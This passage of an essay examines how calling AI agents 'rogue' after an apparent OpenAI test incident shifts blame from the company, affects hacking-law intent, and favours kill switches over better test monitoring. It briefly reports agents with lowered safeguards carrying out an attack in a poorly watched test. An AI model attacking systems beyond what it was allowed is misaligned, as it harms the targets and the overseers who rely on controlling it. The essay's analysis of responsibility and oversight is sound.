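The word "rogue", which Moody criticised as anthropomorphic, can also suggest that the machine, rather than the company, is to blame. OpenAI built the agents, lowered their safeguards and failed to watch the test properly, none of which the phrase "rogue AI" conveys. This could have serious legal effects, because a court that treats the agent as the one who decided to attack may find that no human had the intent a hacking law requires.

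The politicians who used the word "rogue" were often the hardest on OpenAI. Blumenthal wrote of a "rogue operation" and asked the company why it had failed to notice it. Casar wrote in his letter of a "rogue AI model" and also raised the possibility of negligence. Hawley put "Rogue AI" in the title of his hearing and spent much of it demanding that developers pay for the damage. Similarly, when a bank blames its losses on a rogue trader, people still expect the bank to explain why nobody was checking the trades.

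The word "rogue" probably does more harm when people choose a remedy than when they assign blame, because it makes a kill switch sound more relevant than better monitoring of tests.
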